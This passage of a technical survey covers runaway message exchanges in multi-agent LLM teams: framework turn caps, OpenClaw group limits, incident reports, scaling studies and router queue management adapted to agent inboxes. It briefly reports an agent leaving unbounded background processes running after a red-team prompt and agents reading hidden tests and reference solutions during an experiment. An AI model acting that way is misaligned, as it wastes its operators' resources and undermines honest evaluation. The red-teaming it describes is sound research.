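Any counter of this kind depends on the harness passing it on correctly. If an agent reads several messages in one turn, its reply should take the lowest counter, or a chain that is nearly finished could continue as if it were new. Shared files are harder to cover. If one agent saves a note and another finds it and posts about it, the new post looks like the start of a conversation. Sparks and colleagues warn of the same gap when a call passes into the ordinary telephone network and back. If the request's history is lost, neither the hop limit nor the loop check can stop it.

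### Limits in current agent software

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies the harness and other common parts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits that popular frameworks provide. LangChain and CrewAI can cap the number of iterations, the OpenAI Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns, LangGraph has a recursion limit, and AutoGen lets developers set conditions for ending a conversation. LangGraph's limit counts steps, and several agents may act in the same step, so it restricts the depth of a chain of replies rather than the total number of replies. A cap on turns does restrict the total in a chat where one agent speaks at a time.

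OpenClaw, which connects agents to chat services such as Slack, Discord and Telegram, has several rules specifically for groups. The details below come from two pages of its documentation, *Bot loop protection* and *Groups*.

| Rule | Effect on m | Effect on depth or total | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on turns or steps | None | Ends a run at a fixed length | An outer loop can start the run again |
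| OpenClaw's group budget: 4 rounds and 32 turns | None until a limit is reached | Limits both | Each new opening message gets a new budget |
| OpenClaw's pair limit: 20 events in 60 seconds, then a 60-second pause | Zero between the two agents during the pause | Usually ends a fast exchange | Slower exchanges continue |
| Reply only when mentioned | Depends on how many agents each message mentions | No direct limit | Agents can keep mentioning each other |
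| Ban on agents triggering agents | Zero | Chains end with the first replies | Agents cannot ask one another for help |

A cap on turns limits only the loop it covers. Suppose an evaluator agent sends work back to a writer whose turns are capped at ten. Each return restarts the writer's count, so the evaluator can keep sending the work back forever. A rule that ends the chat when an agent writes a certain word is not a firm limit either, because the agent may never write it.

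Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68, in 47 projects (fewer than 1%). Fourteen of the loops were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. The search missed some cases, and it left out exchanges that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. Conversational loops do occur in use. For example, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email and Discord were prone to wasteful ones.

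OpenClaw's group budget addresses the weakness of a plain hop limit by capping the total number of turns at 32 as well as the depth at four rounds. Eight agents can complete all four rounds, using exactly 32 turns. Twenty agents run out of turns during the second round, so some never get to respond to what the others wrote in the first. Turns also stop if every agent passes.

The pair limit restricts speed instead. When a pair exceeds it, OpenClaw ignores further messages between the two for a minute. This often ends the exchange, because a message that never triggers its reader gets no answer. But two agents that each take four seconds to reply exchange only 15 messages a minute, so they never reach the limit and could send 21,600 messages a day. The limit also becomes looser as the group grows, because it applies to each pair separately. If five agents all trigger one another, each can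 post ten messages a minute without any pair exceeding 20.

By default, OpenClaw agents in groups reply only when mentioned, so m depends on the number of agents each message mentions rather than on the size of the group. If messages mention 0.5 agents on average and a mentioned agent always replies, m is 0.5 and the expected total is 2 messages. Messages that do not mention an agent stay available to it as context but do not trigger a model call.

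This protection is weaker on some chat services. On Discord, Telegram and Microsoft Teams, using the reply button on an agent's message counts as mentioning that agent, so two agents that reply to each other this way keep m at 1. On Slack and Mattermost, once an agent has joined a thread, later posts in the thread count as mentioning it. If five agents have joined, each agent's post can again trigger the other four, although a setting turns this off.

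An agent in OpenClaw can also choose to stay silent by returning a set code word. This lowers p, but the agent still has to read the message.

### The objection to fixed caps

A cap on rounds limits useful and useless exchanges alike. A writer and a tester may need twelve rounds to find a difficult bug, but a four-round cap would stop them early while still letting two agents thank each other for four rounds. Evidence from large teams supports this objection. Venkatesh and Cui argue that complex problems need large cascades, in which agents divide up the work and challenge one another's claims. In larger teams, however, more of this activity is repetition or unresolved disagreement.

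One tested rule prompts agents to combine their existing results when they are producing new branches much faster than they are combining results. It does not limit the size of the cascade. The rule improved task success across the conditions tested and helped most where the imbalance was greatest. Detectors based on message content, covered in a later section, also try to separate useful exchanges from useless ones.

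A cap can also end an exchange less wastefully. In *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents work out which of them caused a failure, each agent can make at most eight model calls. If it has not voted by then, the system prompts it to vote immediately. This gets a vote from every agent instead of leaving the discussion unfinished, but an agent that needed another call to check its evidence has to vote without checking.

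Setting a cap too high is less risky when it limits total messages than when it limits depth. A cap of 200 on the total limits the waste from any storm to 200 messages and doesn't interrupt a useful exchange of 50. But each extra hop that a depth cap allows multiplies the possible total by roughly m. It therefore makes sense to set a generous cap on the total as a last resort and use other rules to keep m low.

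### Sending each message to fewer agents

One way to lower m without shortening conversations is to give each message fewer readers. If each agent follows a randomly chosen fraction f of the topics, then

m = p × f × (n − 1).

Suppose each agent replies to a message it reads with probability p, and m is the average number of replies a message receives. With five agents and p = 0.3, following half the topics lowers m from 1.2 to 0.6, and the expected total is 2.5 messages, including the opening one. Larger teams need to be more selective. With 200 agents and p = 0.05, m is about 10 if everyone reads everything. If each agent follows a tenth of the topics, m is just under 1, but the expected total is still about 200 messages. Fixing the number of readers per topic works better. With ten readers and the same p, m is 0.5 however many agents join the team.

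*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) proposes a shared memory in which each agent has access to a defined part and is notified only of changes to that part. In a test with a pool of 200 agents, one update took 201 messages when every agent followed every topic, one from the agent that made the change and one to each of the 200. When each agent followed a tenth of the topics, the number fell by more than 85%, in line with the predicted 21. The number of messages per update therefore depends on how many agents follow the topic, rather than on the size of the population itself.

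This result follows almost directly from the set-up, which assigned topics at random and counted recipients. The test involved no language models or replies, so it measured the load of delivering one update and provides no direct evidence about m.

Sending messages only to agents that follow the topic could reduce m much less than it reduces deliveries. The calculation above treats every reader as equally likely to reply, but agents that follow a topic are probably the ones with something to say about it. If the other readers would not have replied anyway, removing them saves their reading time but leaves m unchanged. The team can also miss an answer when the agent that knows the solution to a problem does not follow the topic in which a colleague raised it.

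## What has been observed in agent teams

Evidence on how agents communicate in practice comes from a few well-documented incidents, which show how a runaway exchange can start and end, and a few controlled studies, which measure how traffic changes with a team's size, task and structure.

### The HurumoAI offsite

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a company where, he told Scientific American, every other co-founder and employee was an AI agent. The agents could not start work by themselves, so at first Ratliff triggered them with messages. He then let them trigger one another, and found that stopping them was even harder than getting them to do anything.

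Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* quotes Ratliff's account of a Slack conversation with his AI agents. He asked the agents how their weekend had been, and they described hikes in the San Francisco Bay Area, which they must have invented. He joked that this sounded like "an offsite in the making". Over two hours the agents posted 150 messages, polling each other on dates, discussing venues and comparing the difficulty of hikes. According to R&D World, this used up $30 of credit with the model provider before Ratliff shut the agents down.

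Ratliff explains that he had set the agents to respond to any incoming message. Each post, including any message telling them to stop, could therefore trigger every other agent in the channel. The cost works out to 20 cents per message, which is high for a line of chat, probably because each post made several agents process their histories again.

This was a runaway exchange, since nobody wanted the offsite and the agents could not have gone on a hike. It may also have been a message storm. One remark led to 150 messages, so m was probably close to or above 1; at 0.9, the expected total is only 10. But the average rate of one message every 48 seconds does not show whether traffic was growing, and it is low enough to stay under a rate limit like OpenClaw's.

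### Four attempts to start a loop

*Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to make a small group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email and Discord. An agent could be triggered by a message, by a heartbeat that prompted it to work through a checklist every 30 minutes by default, or by a scheduled task known as a cron job.

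The looping tests began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It turned out that a person had been posting every few messages, which kept the conversation going. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop with two agents named Ash and Flux, both running the model Kimi K2.5. They made four attempts:

1. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently modified file, checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped.
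2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to monitor the same file, so that checking would always cause a change. Ash handed the job to two background programs that had no stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly described the waste this would cause. It left the two programs running and offered to build a more scalable version.
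3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier posts for those of a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not intervene. After about six minutes Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
4. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's every message with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for about an hour, and along the way they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. They then cancelled the cron jobs that kept the relay going.

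People usually cite the fourth attempt with different figures. An earlier version of the work said that the exchange lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and went on for over a week before the owner intervened. The project's later web report, *Agents of Chaos*, says instead that it lasted about one hour on 8 February and that the agents ended it themselves. It gives no token total. The later version is more likely to be right because it gives the date and links to the conversation logs.

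After the correction, the incident no longer shows that agents will carry on for days until somebody stops them. The instruction required exactly one answer to each message, which set m to 1, and the agents still ended the exchange themselves. Even by the original figures, they wasted little. Spread over nine days, 60,000 tokens is fewer than five a minute, and a single model call with a long conversation history can use more than 60,000.

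The background programs from the second attempt are arguably the more worrying result. They exchanged no messages, so a cap on replies or turns would not have stopped them.

Two other episodes from the project are closer to everyday use. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering emails it had already answered, because nobody had specified when its task was finished. The researchers eventually solved this by restricting it to unread emails. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash to leave a Discord server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to block incoming messages, so it responded again whenever someone new addressed it.

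For most of the two weeks, the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously.

### How message counts grow with team size

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) analysed 1,902 runs in which teams of Claude Code agents wrote small Python programs. They logged every message and the files that agents read and wrote through their tools. Any agent could write to one teammate or the whole team. Messages waited until the recipient used a tool to collect them, unlike at HurumoAI, where each message was a trigger.

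The teams worked on two kinds of task. In the distributed task, the experimenters split the specification of one function into four parts and divided them among the agents, so the team had to reconstruct the full specification. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a data-processing pipeline and had to agree with its neighbours on how their steps would fit together.

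On the distributed task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. All 30 of these runs passed the tests, so the larger teams' extra messages brought no visible benefit. On the chained task, the number of messages grew in proportion to n^1.92, where n is the number of agents, so doubling the team multiplied the messages by 3.8. That is almost as much as if every agent had held a separate conversation with every other.

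Destefanis and Aste attribute most of the growth in messages to introductions, meaning the first message from one agent to another, rather than to sustained conversations. On the distributed task, each agent sent each teammate an average of about three messages in teams of two, but 1.27 in teams of eight. Eight agents form 56 sender–recipient pairs, so one introduction per pair would account for 56 of the 71 messages.

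On the distributed task, in one of the two rounds of data collection, 90% of the pairs that ever made contact had done so within roughly the first fifth of the messaging period. In the other round, teams of eight took about three-fifths of the period to reach 90%.

This explanation fits the chained task better than the distributed one. In eight-agent teams, each agent kept up repeated contact with an average of 5.5 of its seven possible partners on the distributed task, compared with three on the chained task. The agents also had to introduce themselves because nobody told them who held which part of the specification. A list of names and responsibilities in each agent's prompt might have made many of these introductions unnecessary.

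Some of the traffic came from agents with too little to do. When eight agents shared the four-part specification, four of them held no part of it and had to ask the others for everything. Those four sent 62% of all messages, an average of 13.7 each, compared with 8.4 for the agents that held a part. The increase in traffic between four and eight agents on this task is therefore partly an effect of overstaffing. Limiting how often these agents write would reduce the traffic they add, but a smaller team would avoid it altogether.

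To separate the two effects, Destefanis and Aste built a longer chain with sixteen steps, one for each agent in the largest team. Teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages per run, so growth stopped somewhere between eight and sixteen agents. The sixteen-agent teams had switched from messaging individual teammates to broadcasting to the whole team, and 12 of their 20 runs used only broadcasts.

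Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents to the largest teams did not increase messaging. That is true of the number of messages sent, but a broadcast to a team of sixteen has fifteen readers. The next table estimates the reading load, assuming every agent reads every broadcast.

| | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to one teammate, per run | 34.6 | 12.2 |
| Broadcasts, per run | 12.3 | 34.0 |
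| Estimated readings, whole team | 121 | 522 |
| Estimated readings, per agent | 15 | 33 |

The number of messages sent is about the same at both team sizes, but each agent in the larger team has about twice as much to read, and the team as a whole has over four times as much. Because agents use most of their resources processing what they receive, a dashboard that counted only posts would miss this increase in load.

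More discussion did not always produce agreement. In a version with eight steps that calculated invoices, teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, while teams of eight failed all ten. In the teams of eight, each agent had one step. One agent had instructions to pass on the tax unrounded, and the next had instructions to round everything once at the end, so each knew half of the rule. These teams discussed rounding in every run and sent more messages than the teams of four, but never settled it. In smaller teams, a single agent had both steps and could see the whole rule. Allowing more messages would probably not have prevented the failures, though limiting them would have reduced the resources used in the failed runs.

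These counts also vary widely between batches of runs. Destefanis and Aste collected the runs without a named coordinator twice, with identical prompts and the same model. On the distributed task, message counts differed significantly between the two batches in 13 of 27 matched conditions, and one condition averaged 31.4 messages in one batch and 2.0 in the other. The growth exponent was 1.76 in one batch and 2.44 in the other. On the chained task, no condition differed significantly, probably because the task largely determines who needs to talk to whom. A single run of a loosely defined task is therefore a poor guide to how many messages its agents will usually send.

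### Shared files as a replacement for messages

Destefanis and Aste also varied the rules on files. Some teams could create no files except the finished program, some could use files as they liked, and some had to share all information through files. A file can replace many messages, because an agent writes it once and any number of teammates can read it.

On the distributed task, making files compulsory reduced the tokens that eight-agent teams wrote by about 42%, compared with teams that were free to choose. The reduction was 36% in one batch and 49% in the other. For teams of four, it was about 25%. The stored context that the model reprocessed also fell, from about 10.5 million tokens per run to 6.6 million. The model reprocessed many times more tokens than the agents wrote, so this second saving may matter more, even though providers charge less for cached text.

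On the chained task, the same rule increased the tokens written by about 17% for teams of four and 10% for teams of eight. These teams already passed their work along in files, so the rule added files to write and read without replacing many messages. With sixteen agents, token use rose from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run succeeded with or without the rule. Compulsory files therefore seem worthwhile only where agents would otherwise repeat the same information to one teammate after another.

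The main experiment was flawed because the agents could access the hidden tests and the reference solution, and in some runs they read them. Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important eight-agent conditions on the distributed task in 244 further runs, with decoys in place of those files. Compulsory files again replaced most messages. When the agents' instructions did not conflict, messages fell from 119 to 21 per run.

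The benefit also depends on what the harness does when a file changes. In this experiment, a new file had no effect until somebody opened it. In a system like Agensh, where a change to the shared code wakes other agents, moving information from messages to files would remove the repetition but might wake agents just as often.

### Assigned work and self-organised work

A team's message traffic also depends on whether its agents need to discuss who does what. Mieczkowski and colleagues, who found that teams were faster when work was assigned in advance, also counted messages. Their teams had one to five agents and 20 small functions to write. In each round, every agent received the current task list and wrote a reply, which could include actions such as claiming a task or editing a file.

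Across all runs combined, teams that divided the work themselves sent significantly more messages than teams with assigned tasks. Message counts also rose with team size (correlation 0.48), but team size explains about a quarter of the variation, so other differences between the runs mattered more.

The self-organised teams also had more idle rounds, in which agents wrote messages but completed no task. In these rounds, some agents tried to claim the same work and others discussed what to do next. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but did not finish faster.

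The true difference may be larger. Mieczkowski and colleagues reran any team that failed to finish within the maximum number of rounds, and they left out runs that still failed. All 91 retries were for self-organised teams. If those runs failed because the agents spent their rounds talking, the published comparison excludes the worst cases.

In one of their example runs, 45% of replies contributed nothing. An agent with no task repeatedly reported that it was idle and congratulated a colleague on each function that colleague finished. In another run, an agent waiting for a colleague sent the same message in 13 consecutive rounds, saying that it was still blocked and standing by.

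Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that the agents wrote so much to avoid being idle. A simpler explanation is that the harness required a reply from every agent in every round, even those with nothing to do. The agents would have sent these messages even if no one answered, so limiting replies to replies would have made little difference. Letting an agent skip rounds until its task list changes would address the cause.

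Appointing a leader does not necessarily reduce traffic among the other agents. In some of Destefanis and Aste's teams, one agent's prompt named it as the coordinator, but the agents could all still write to each other directly. Messages did not concentrate on the coordinator, and success did not reliably improve. A leader reduces the number of links only if the harness or the agents' own habits route messages through it.

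### Turns, messages and tokens under different structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. Centralised teams had one agent that assigned and combined the work, while agents in decentralised teams debated among themselves. Hybrid teams had a central agent but also allowed some direct messages between the others.

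| Structure | Turns per task | Extra turns compared with one agent | Messages per turn | Messages per task (estimated) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 0 | 0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 0 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 10.7 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 10.8 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 10.6 | 45.2% |

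Multiplying the average number of turns by the average number of messages per turn gives an estimate of about eleven messages per task for each of the three kinds of team that communicated. Hybrid teams took far more turns than the others, but apparently not because they sent more messages.

This affects how to read the study's formula for the number of turns T in a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

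The formula gives 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. Its exponent looks similar to the near-quadratic growth in messages that Destefanis and Aste found, but it describes turns, which can increase while messages do not. The formula is also fitted to averages for whole structures with no more than four agents, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. With three agents, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and decentralised ones 26.1, a difference that a formula based only on the number of agents can't reproduce.

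Kim and colleagues also report diminishing returns to messages, with success levelling off at about 0.39 messages per turn. They describe the relationship as

S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c),

where S is the success rate and c is the number of messages per turn. The evidence for this is thin. Only three of the structures exchanged any messages, so it is hard to separate the effect of message density from the effect of structure. The formula predicts a 33% success rate for hybrid teams, which in fact succeeded 45% of the time. In a regression over all 260 combinations, message density had no statistically significant effect on success. It may well be true that additional messages become less useful, but these data do not establish where that happens.

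Performance also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel. They did 50% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the last. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns. The team gave one agent the recipe to research, another the inventory to check and a third the object to make. Only the third job was necessary, and the agents exchanged messages only because the team had split the task needlessly.

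In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) ran eight web-development tasks with 1 to 32 agents. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the team's total rose throughout, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. Wu and colleagues describe about eight agents as the most efficient size, but tokens per agent is a questionable measure of efficiency, because sharing a task among more agents lowers it even when the task as a whole uses more tokens.

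Their data do bear on traffic, because if tokens per agent rise as the team grows, total token use must grow faster than the number of agents. This would happen if each new agent gave all the others more to read. But duplicated work could have the same effect, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate communication from the rest of the agents' token use.

### Growing traffic and message storms

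In most of these experiments, larger teams used more messages, turns or tokens, often out of proportion to their size. These totals don't show whether messages were multiplying, because the same total can occur with very different values of m. If eight agents each introduce themselves to the other seven and nobody replies, the team sends 56 messages and m is zero. A single message that sets off a chain of 55 replies also produces 56 messages, but m is close to 1 and the chain might have continued. To estimate m, the harness would have to record which earlier message, if any, prompted each new one.

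The distinction affects which remedy to use. Limits on replies would not prevent a round of unanswered introductions, but a list of each agent's role, or a smaller team, could prevent much of that traffic. Neither would have stopped the HurumoAI agents, which presumably could already identify their colleagues and kept replying to them.

The timing of messages in Destefanis and Aste's runs looks more like introductions than a storm. Agents made most of their new contacts near the start, and later messages passed mainly between agents that had already been in touch. In a storm, each round of messages would tend to be at least as large as the one before. However, a storm was unlikely under these conditions, because the agents had a definite task to finish and could leave messages unread until they chose to collect them. At HurumoAI, by contrast, the conversation had no natural end and every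 message woke its readers. The controlled studies therefore provide little evidence about how often storms would occur in systems with automatic triggers.

These incidents don't show how common runaway exchanges are. Ratliff's experience comes from one company with unusually permissive settings, and it became known because it made a good story. *Agents of Chaos* reports deliberate attempts to cause loops and states that it did not aim to estimate failure rates. Published cases could make runaway exchanges seem more common than they are, because exchanges that end normally rarely attract attention, or less common, because slow runaway exchanges that waste a few dollars a week are also rarely noticed. The closest available figure is from Hou and colleagues, who confirmed loops without an effective limit in fewer than 1% of the agent projects they searched. That figure describes what the code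 permits, and some of those loops may never have run away in use.

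## Queue management: what to drop, delay, mark or merge

Limits on replies reduce the number of messages that agents send, but an agent can still receive more than it can read. Its harness then has to choose which messages to delay, which to discard and what to tell the senders about the overload. Routers make the same choices about packets, and network engineers call the rules for making them queue management.

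### Loss, delay and marks

A router's queue can produce three kinds of congestion signal. As the queue grows, packets take longer to arrive, so senders see more delay. If the router discards a packet, the sender eventually notices the loss. The router can also mark a packet to show that the link is congested, then forward it.

A good signal uses few resources, so that it does not add to the overload, and reaches senders early enough for them to slow down before the queue overflows. It should also be hard to fake and come from the shared bottleneck rather than an unrelated fault.

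Delay can signal congestion before any packet is lost and without extra traffic, but a sender cannot easily tell whether a long queue or a long route is causing the delay. Floyd and Jacobson (1993), in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance*, therefore argue that the router is the best place to detect congestion, because it can track its own queue over time and handles all the traffic that shares that queue.

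Packet loss is hard for a receiver to hide, because it needs the missing data. Loss also wastes the capacity the network has already used on the packet, and it is an ambiguous sign of congestion because faulty equipment loses packets too. *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management* (Baker and Fairhurst, 2015), the internet's best-practice guide on the subject, calls signalling by loss "a necessary evil" and advises senders to assume that a loss may mean congestion.

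A mark adds little overhead and gives early warning directly from the congested router. But it works only if the receiver reports it to the sender and the sender slows down.

Delay is an especially poor signal of overload in agents. A colleague that has not answered after ten minutes may have a full inbox, but it may also be partway through a long turn or have decided that no answer was necessary. The colleague's harness can measure the inbox directly, so it can detect an overload more reliably than the sender can.

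### Dropping only when the queue is full

Under the simplest rule, tail drop, the router accepts packets until the queue is full, then rejects new arrivals until there is room. Senders get no loss signal before the queue overflows, so it can stay almost full for long periods. Every packet then waits a long time, and a few connections can fill the queue and shut out the rest.

Tail drop can also make senders speed up and slow down in step. When a burst of packets reaches a full queue, many connections lose packets at about the same time. They cut their rates together, which leaves the link partly idle, then raise them together until the queue overflows again. This is why keeping queues short can increase throughput as well as reduce delay, as Baker and Fairhurst point out.

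When the queue is full, the router could instead drop a random packet or the one at the front. Either choice stops a few connections from shutting out the others, but the queue stays full. To keep the queue short, the router has to signal congestion before the queue fills, an approach called active queue management.

### Random early detection

Floyd and Jacobson's method, random early detection or RED, starts with a running average of the queue length. On each arrival at a non-empty queue, the router updates the average:

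new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × current length.

The weight w is small (0.002 in their main example), so a brief burst hardly changes the average. The router compares the average with two thresholds. Below the lower one it does nothing, and above the upper one it signals on every arriving packet, either by dropping it or by marking it. In between, the probability of a signal rises in a straight line:

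p = p_max × (average − lower) / (upper − lower).

With thresholds of 5 and 15 packets and a p_max of 2%, an average queue of 10 packets gives a probability p of 1%. To space the signals evenly, the router then raises the probability to p/(1 − cp), where c is the number of packets since the last signal. If p stays at 1%, the raised probability reaches 2% at the fiftieth packet and 100% at the ninety-ninth.

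Because packets are chosen at random, connections slow down at different times, and those that send the most packets receive the most signals. In a simulation with four connections, the queue never exceeded 40 packets and the connections did not synchronize.

RED's settings are hard to choose because they depend on the traffic. Baker and Fairhurst report that RED's use has remained limited for this reason, and they no longer recommend it as the default. A rule based on inbox length would have the same weakness, because 15 waiting messages may take one agent a minute to read and another an hour.

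### CoDel

A newer method, CoDel (controlled delay), measures how long packets have waited instead of how many are waiting. *Controlled Delay Active Queue Management* (Nichols, Jacobson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a good queue, which absorbs a burst and then empties, from a bad queue, which persists and only adds delay. For example, if a sender keeps 25 packets in transit on a path that can hold 20, the other five are always in a queue, and removing them would not reduce the sending rate.

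To detect a bad queue, CoDel uses the shortest recent wait. The average would be misleading, because a burst that clears completely every round trip still produces a positive average wait. If even the luckiest packet had to wait, the queue is not emptying. The algorithm has two settings, a target of 5 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, and works as follows:

1. The router records each packet's arrival time and calculates its wait when it reaches the front of the queue.
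2. If every wait has exceeded the target for a full interval, the router drops the packet at the front.
3. If waits stay above the target, the router drops another packet after 100 milliseconds, then after 71, 58 and 50. The gap after the nth drop is the interval divided by √n.
4. As soon as a packet waits less than the target, dropping stops. The router also stops if another drop would leave the queue almost empty.

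The interval should be about as long as a round trip, so that senders have time to react to one drop before the next. The target should be 5 to 10% of the interval, which keeps the link almost fully used with very little delay. The same settings suit fast and slow links, because a 5-millisecond wait adds the same delay on both.

### Explicit congestion notification

Both methods can mark packets instead of dropping them. Ramakrishnan, Floyd and Black (2001), in *The Addition of Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) to IP*, define how this works on the internet:

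1. The sender sets a code in each packet to show that it understands marks.
2. A router that would otherwise drop the packet as a warning changes the code to "congestion experienced" and forwards the packet.
3. The receiver reports the mark in its next acknowledgement.
4. The sender slows down as it would after a single loss, at most once per round trip, and confirms this in its next packet.

A receiver could hide marks to get its data faster. The standard makes this riskier by providing two codes for unmarked packets. If the sender chooses between them at random and the receiver has to report which it saw, a receiver that hides a mark must guess the original code. Its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Senders can also ignore marks, so Baker and Fairhurst insist that routers still drop packets when the load becomes excessive.

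An older mechanism, Source Quench, sent the warning back to the sender as a separate message, which added traffic when the network was already busy. Bortzmeyer (2012), in *RFC 6633 : Deprecation of ICMP Source Quench messages*, notes that all implementations already ignored these messages, partly for security reasons. The internet's standards body formally abandoned them that year. ECN avoids the extra traffic by marking packets that are already travelling.

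### Fair queueing

All the methods so far can work with a single queue shared by all senders. Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, proposed giving each sender its own queue and taking one packet from each in turn. Under this rule, called fair queueing, a sender gains nothing by flooding the router, because the extra packets only lengthen its own queue. Its best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) developed the idea and found that it also reduced delay for senders that used less than their share.

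Fair queueing decides whose packet goes next but does not limit the length of the queues, so Baker and Fairhurst recommend combining it with active queue management. Nagle pointed out that a sender can exploit fair queueing by pretending to be many senders. An agent that can start helper agents could do this unintentionally, so a harness might do better to keep one queue per owner.

### An overloaded inbox

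Suppose 12 messages a minute reach an agent that can handle 10. The backlog grows by two messages a minute, so after an hour 120 are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 minutes.

Some messages go out of date while they wait in the queue. Suppose a tester reports at 10:00 that the login page is broken, and at 10:04 that a colleague has fixed it. An overloaded agent reads the first report at 10:12, rewrites code that already works and announces the repair. The tester replies that the page was already fixed, and the colleague asks why its code has changed. The outdated message has led to three more, two of them sent to the overloaded agent.

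If three in every ten messages the agent handles prompt a correction, arrivals rise from 12 to 15 a minute and the backlog grows by five a minute instead of two. The overload can then sustain itself. Even if the original traffic fell to eight a minute, three corrections a minute would bring the total to 11, more than the 10 the agent can handle.

Discarding old messages does not solve this if the agent keeps reading in order. Nagle considered a router with unlimited memory whose packets expire after a fixed time. Under overload, the queue grows until packets expire before they reach the front. The router discards those and forwards packets that are about to expire, which then expire at the next router. The network stays fully loaded without delivering anything. Nagle tried to produce this state on a real network, but the connection aborted with 916 packets in the queue, before they could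 expire.

An overloaded agent that skipped messages more than ten minutes old would spend its time answering messages that were nearly ten minutes old. If each answer waited in another overloaded inbox, it would probably be useless by the time anyone read it. Reading the newest messages first would avoid this, but some old messages would never get read.

### An inbox rule based on age

A better approach is to slow the senders down early. CoDel's method can be adapted for this, although its settings need to be much longer because a round trip between agents can take minutes. The following rule uses an interval of five minutes and a target of 30 seconds:

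1. The harness records how long each message has waited when the agent reads it.
2. If every wait has exceeded 30 seconds for five minutes, the harness returns a mark to the sender of the next message. The agent still reads the message.
3. If waits stay long, the harness returns further marks after 5 minutes, then 3.5, then 2.9, and so on.
4. As soon as a message waits less than 30 seconds, marking stops.

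The mark should travel in the automatic delivery receipt, which the sender's harness stores until the sender's next turn. An ordinary message would wake the sender and might prompt an apology, adding to the traffic the mark was meant to reduce.

In the example, waits first reach 30 seconds at minute 3, so the first mark goes out at minute 8, when 16 messages are waiting. A 120-message inbox that only rejected new messages when full would give no warning for an hour. Suppose four agents each send three messages a minute, and each mark makes a different agent immediately halve its rate. The second mark, at minute 13, brings arrivals down to nine a minute, and the backlog starts to shrink. After four marks, the wait falls below 30 seconds at about minute 21. By then only six messages a minute are arriving, so the senders also need a rule for speeding up again, which additive increase provides.

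Marking works only if senders slow down in response. A model may read the mark and keep sending at the same rate, so its harness should enforce the lower rate by holding messages back.

### When the oldest message is a safety warning

Suppose the oldest unread message is "Do not run the migration script. It deletes customer records." What happens to that message depends heavily on which rule the queue uses. For fair queueing, the table assumes that one busy agent sends nine of the 12 messages a minute and three quiet agents send one each.

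| Inbox rule | What happens to the warning |
|---|---|
| Reject new messages when full | The agent reads it after up to 12 minutes, but a warning that reaches a full inbox never gets in |
| Drop the oldest message when full | The harness discards it |
| RED with drops | It has a small chance of being discarded on arrival |
| CoDel with drops | The harness discards it if a drop is due when it reaches the front |
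| The age rule above, with marks only | The agent reads it, but possibly too late |
| Fair queueing | A quiet agent's warning waits under half a minute, but the busy agent's waits about 17 minutes after an hour of overload |

Dropping a packet is usually safe because the sender keeps a copy and resends it, but an agent that has posted a warning may never check whether anyone read it. Age is also a poor guide to whether a message still matters. A status report is out of date once the next one arrives, whereas a warning holds until somebody withdraws it. A harness should therefore discard a message only if a later one replaces it or the sender has given it an expiry time.

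Even if nothing is discarded, the agent may run the script before it reaches the warning. Senders could label urgent messages for the harness to deliver first, much as some of the routers Floyd and Jacobson describe drop "optional" packets before "essential" ones. An agent that wants a quick answer could easily misuse the label by calling everything urgent. Allowing each sender only one unread urgent message at a time would limit this. Labels would not help with a warning that its sender failed to mark as urgent.

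### What an inbox can do that a router cannot

A router forwards packets without interpreting their contents. A harness can compare messages, and can call a model to read them.

Removing exact duplicates is the safest use of this ability. For the reviewer agent whose colleagues kept resending unanswered questions, keeping one copy of each question would return the load to its original level and end the overload. If several agents ask the same question, the harness has to send the answer to all of them, or some will ask again.

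The harness can also keep only the latest report on each subject. In the login example, the agent would then see the 10:04 report of the fix and never act on the 10:00 report of the fault. Reading both reports in one batch would probably work too. Batching is an advantage over a router, which has to send its packets one at a time.

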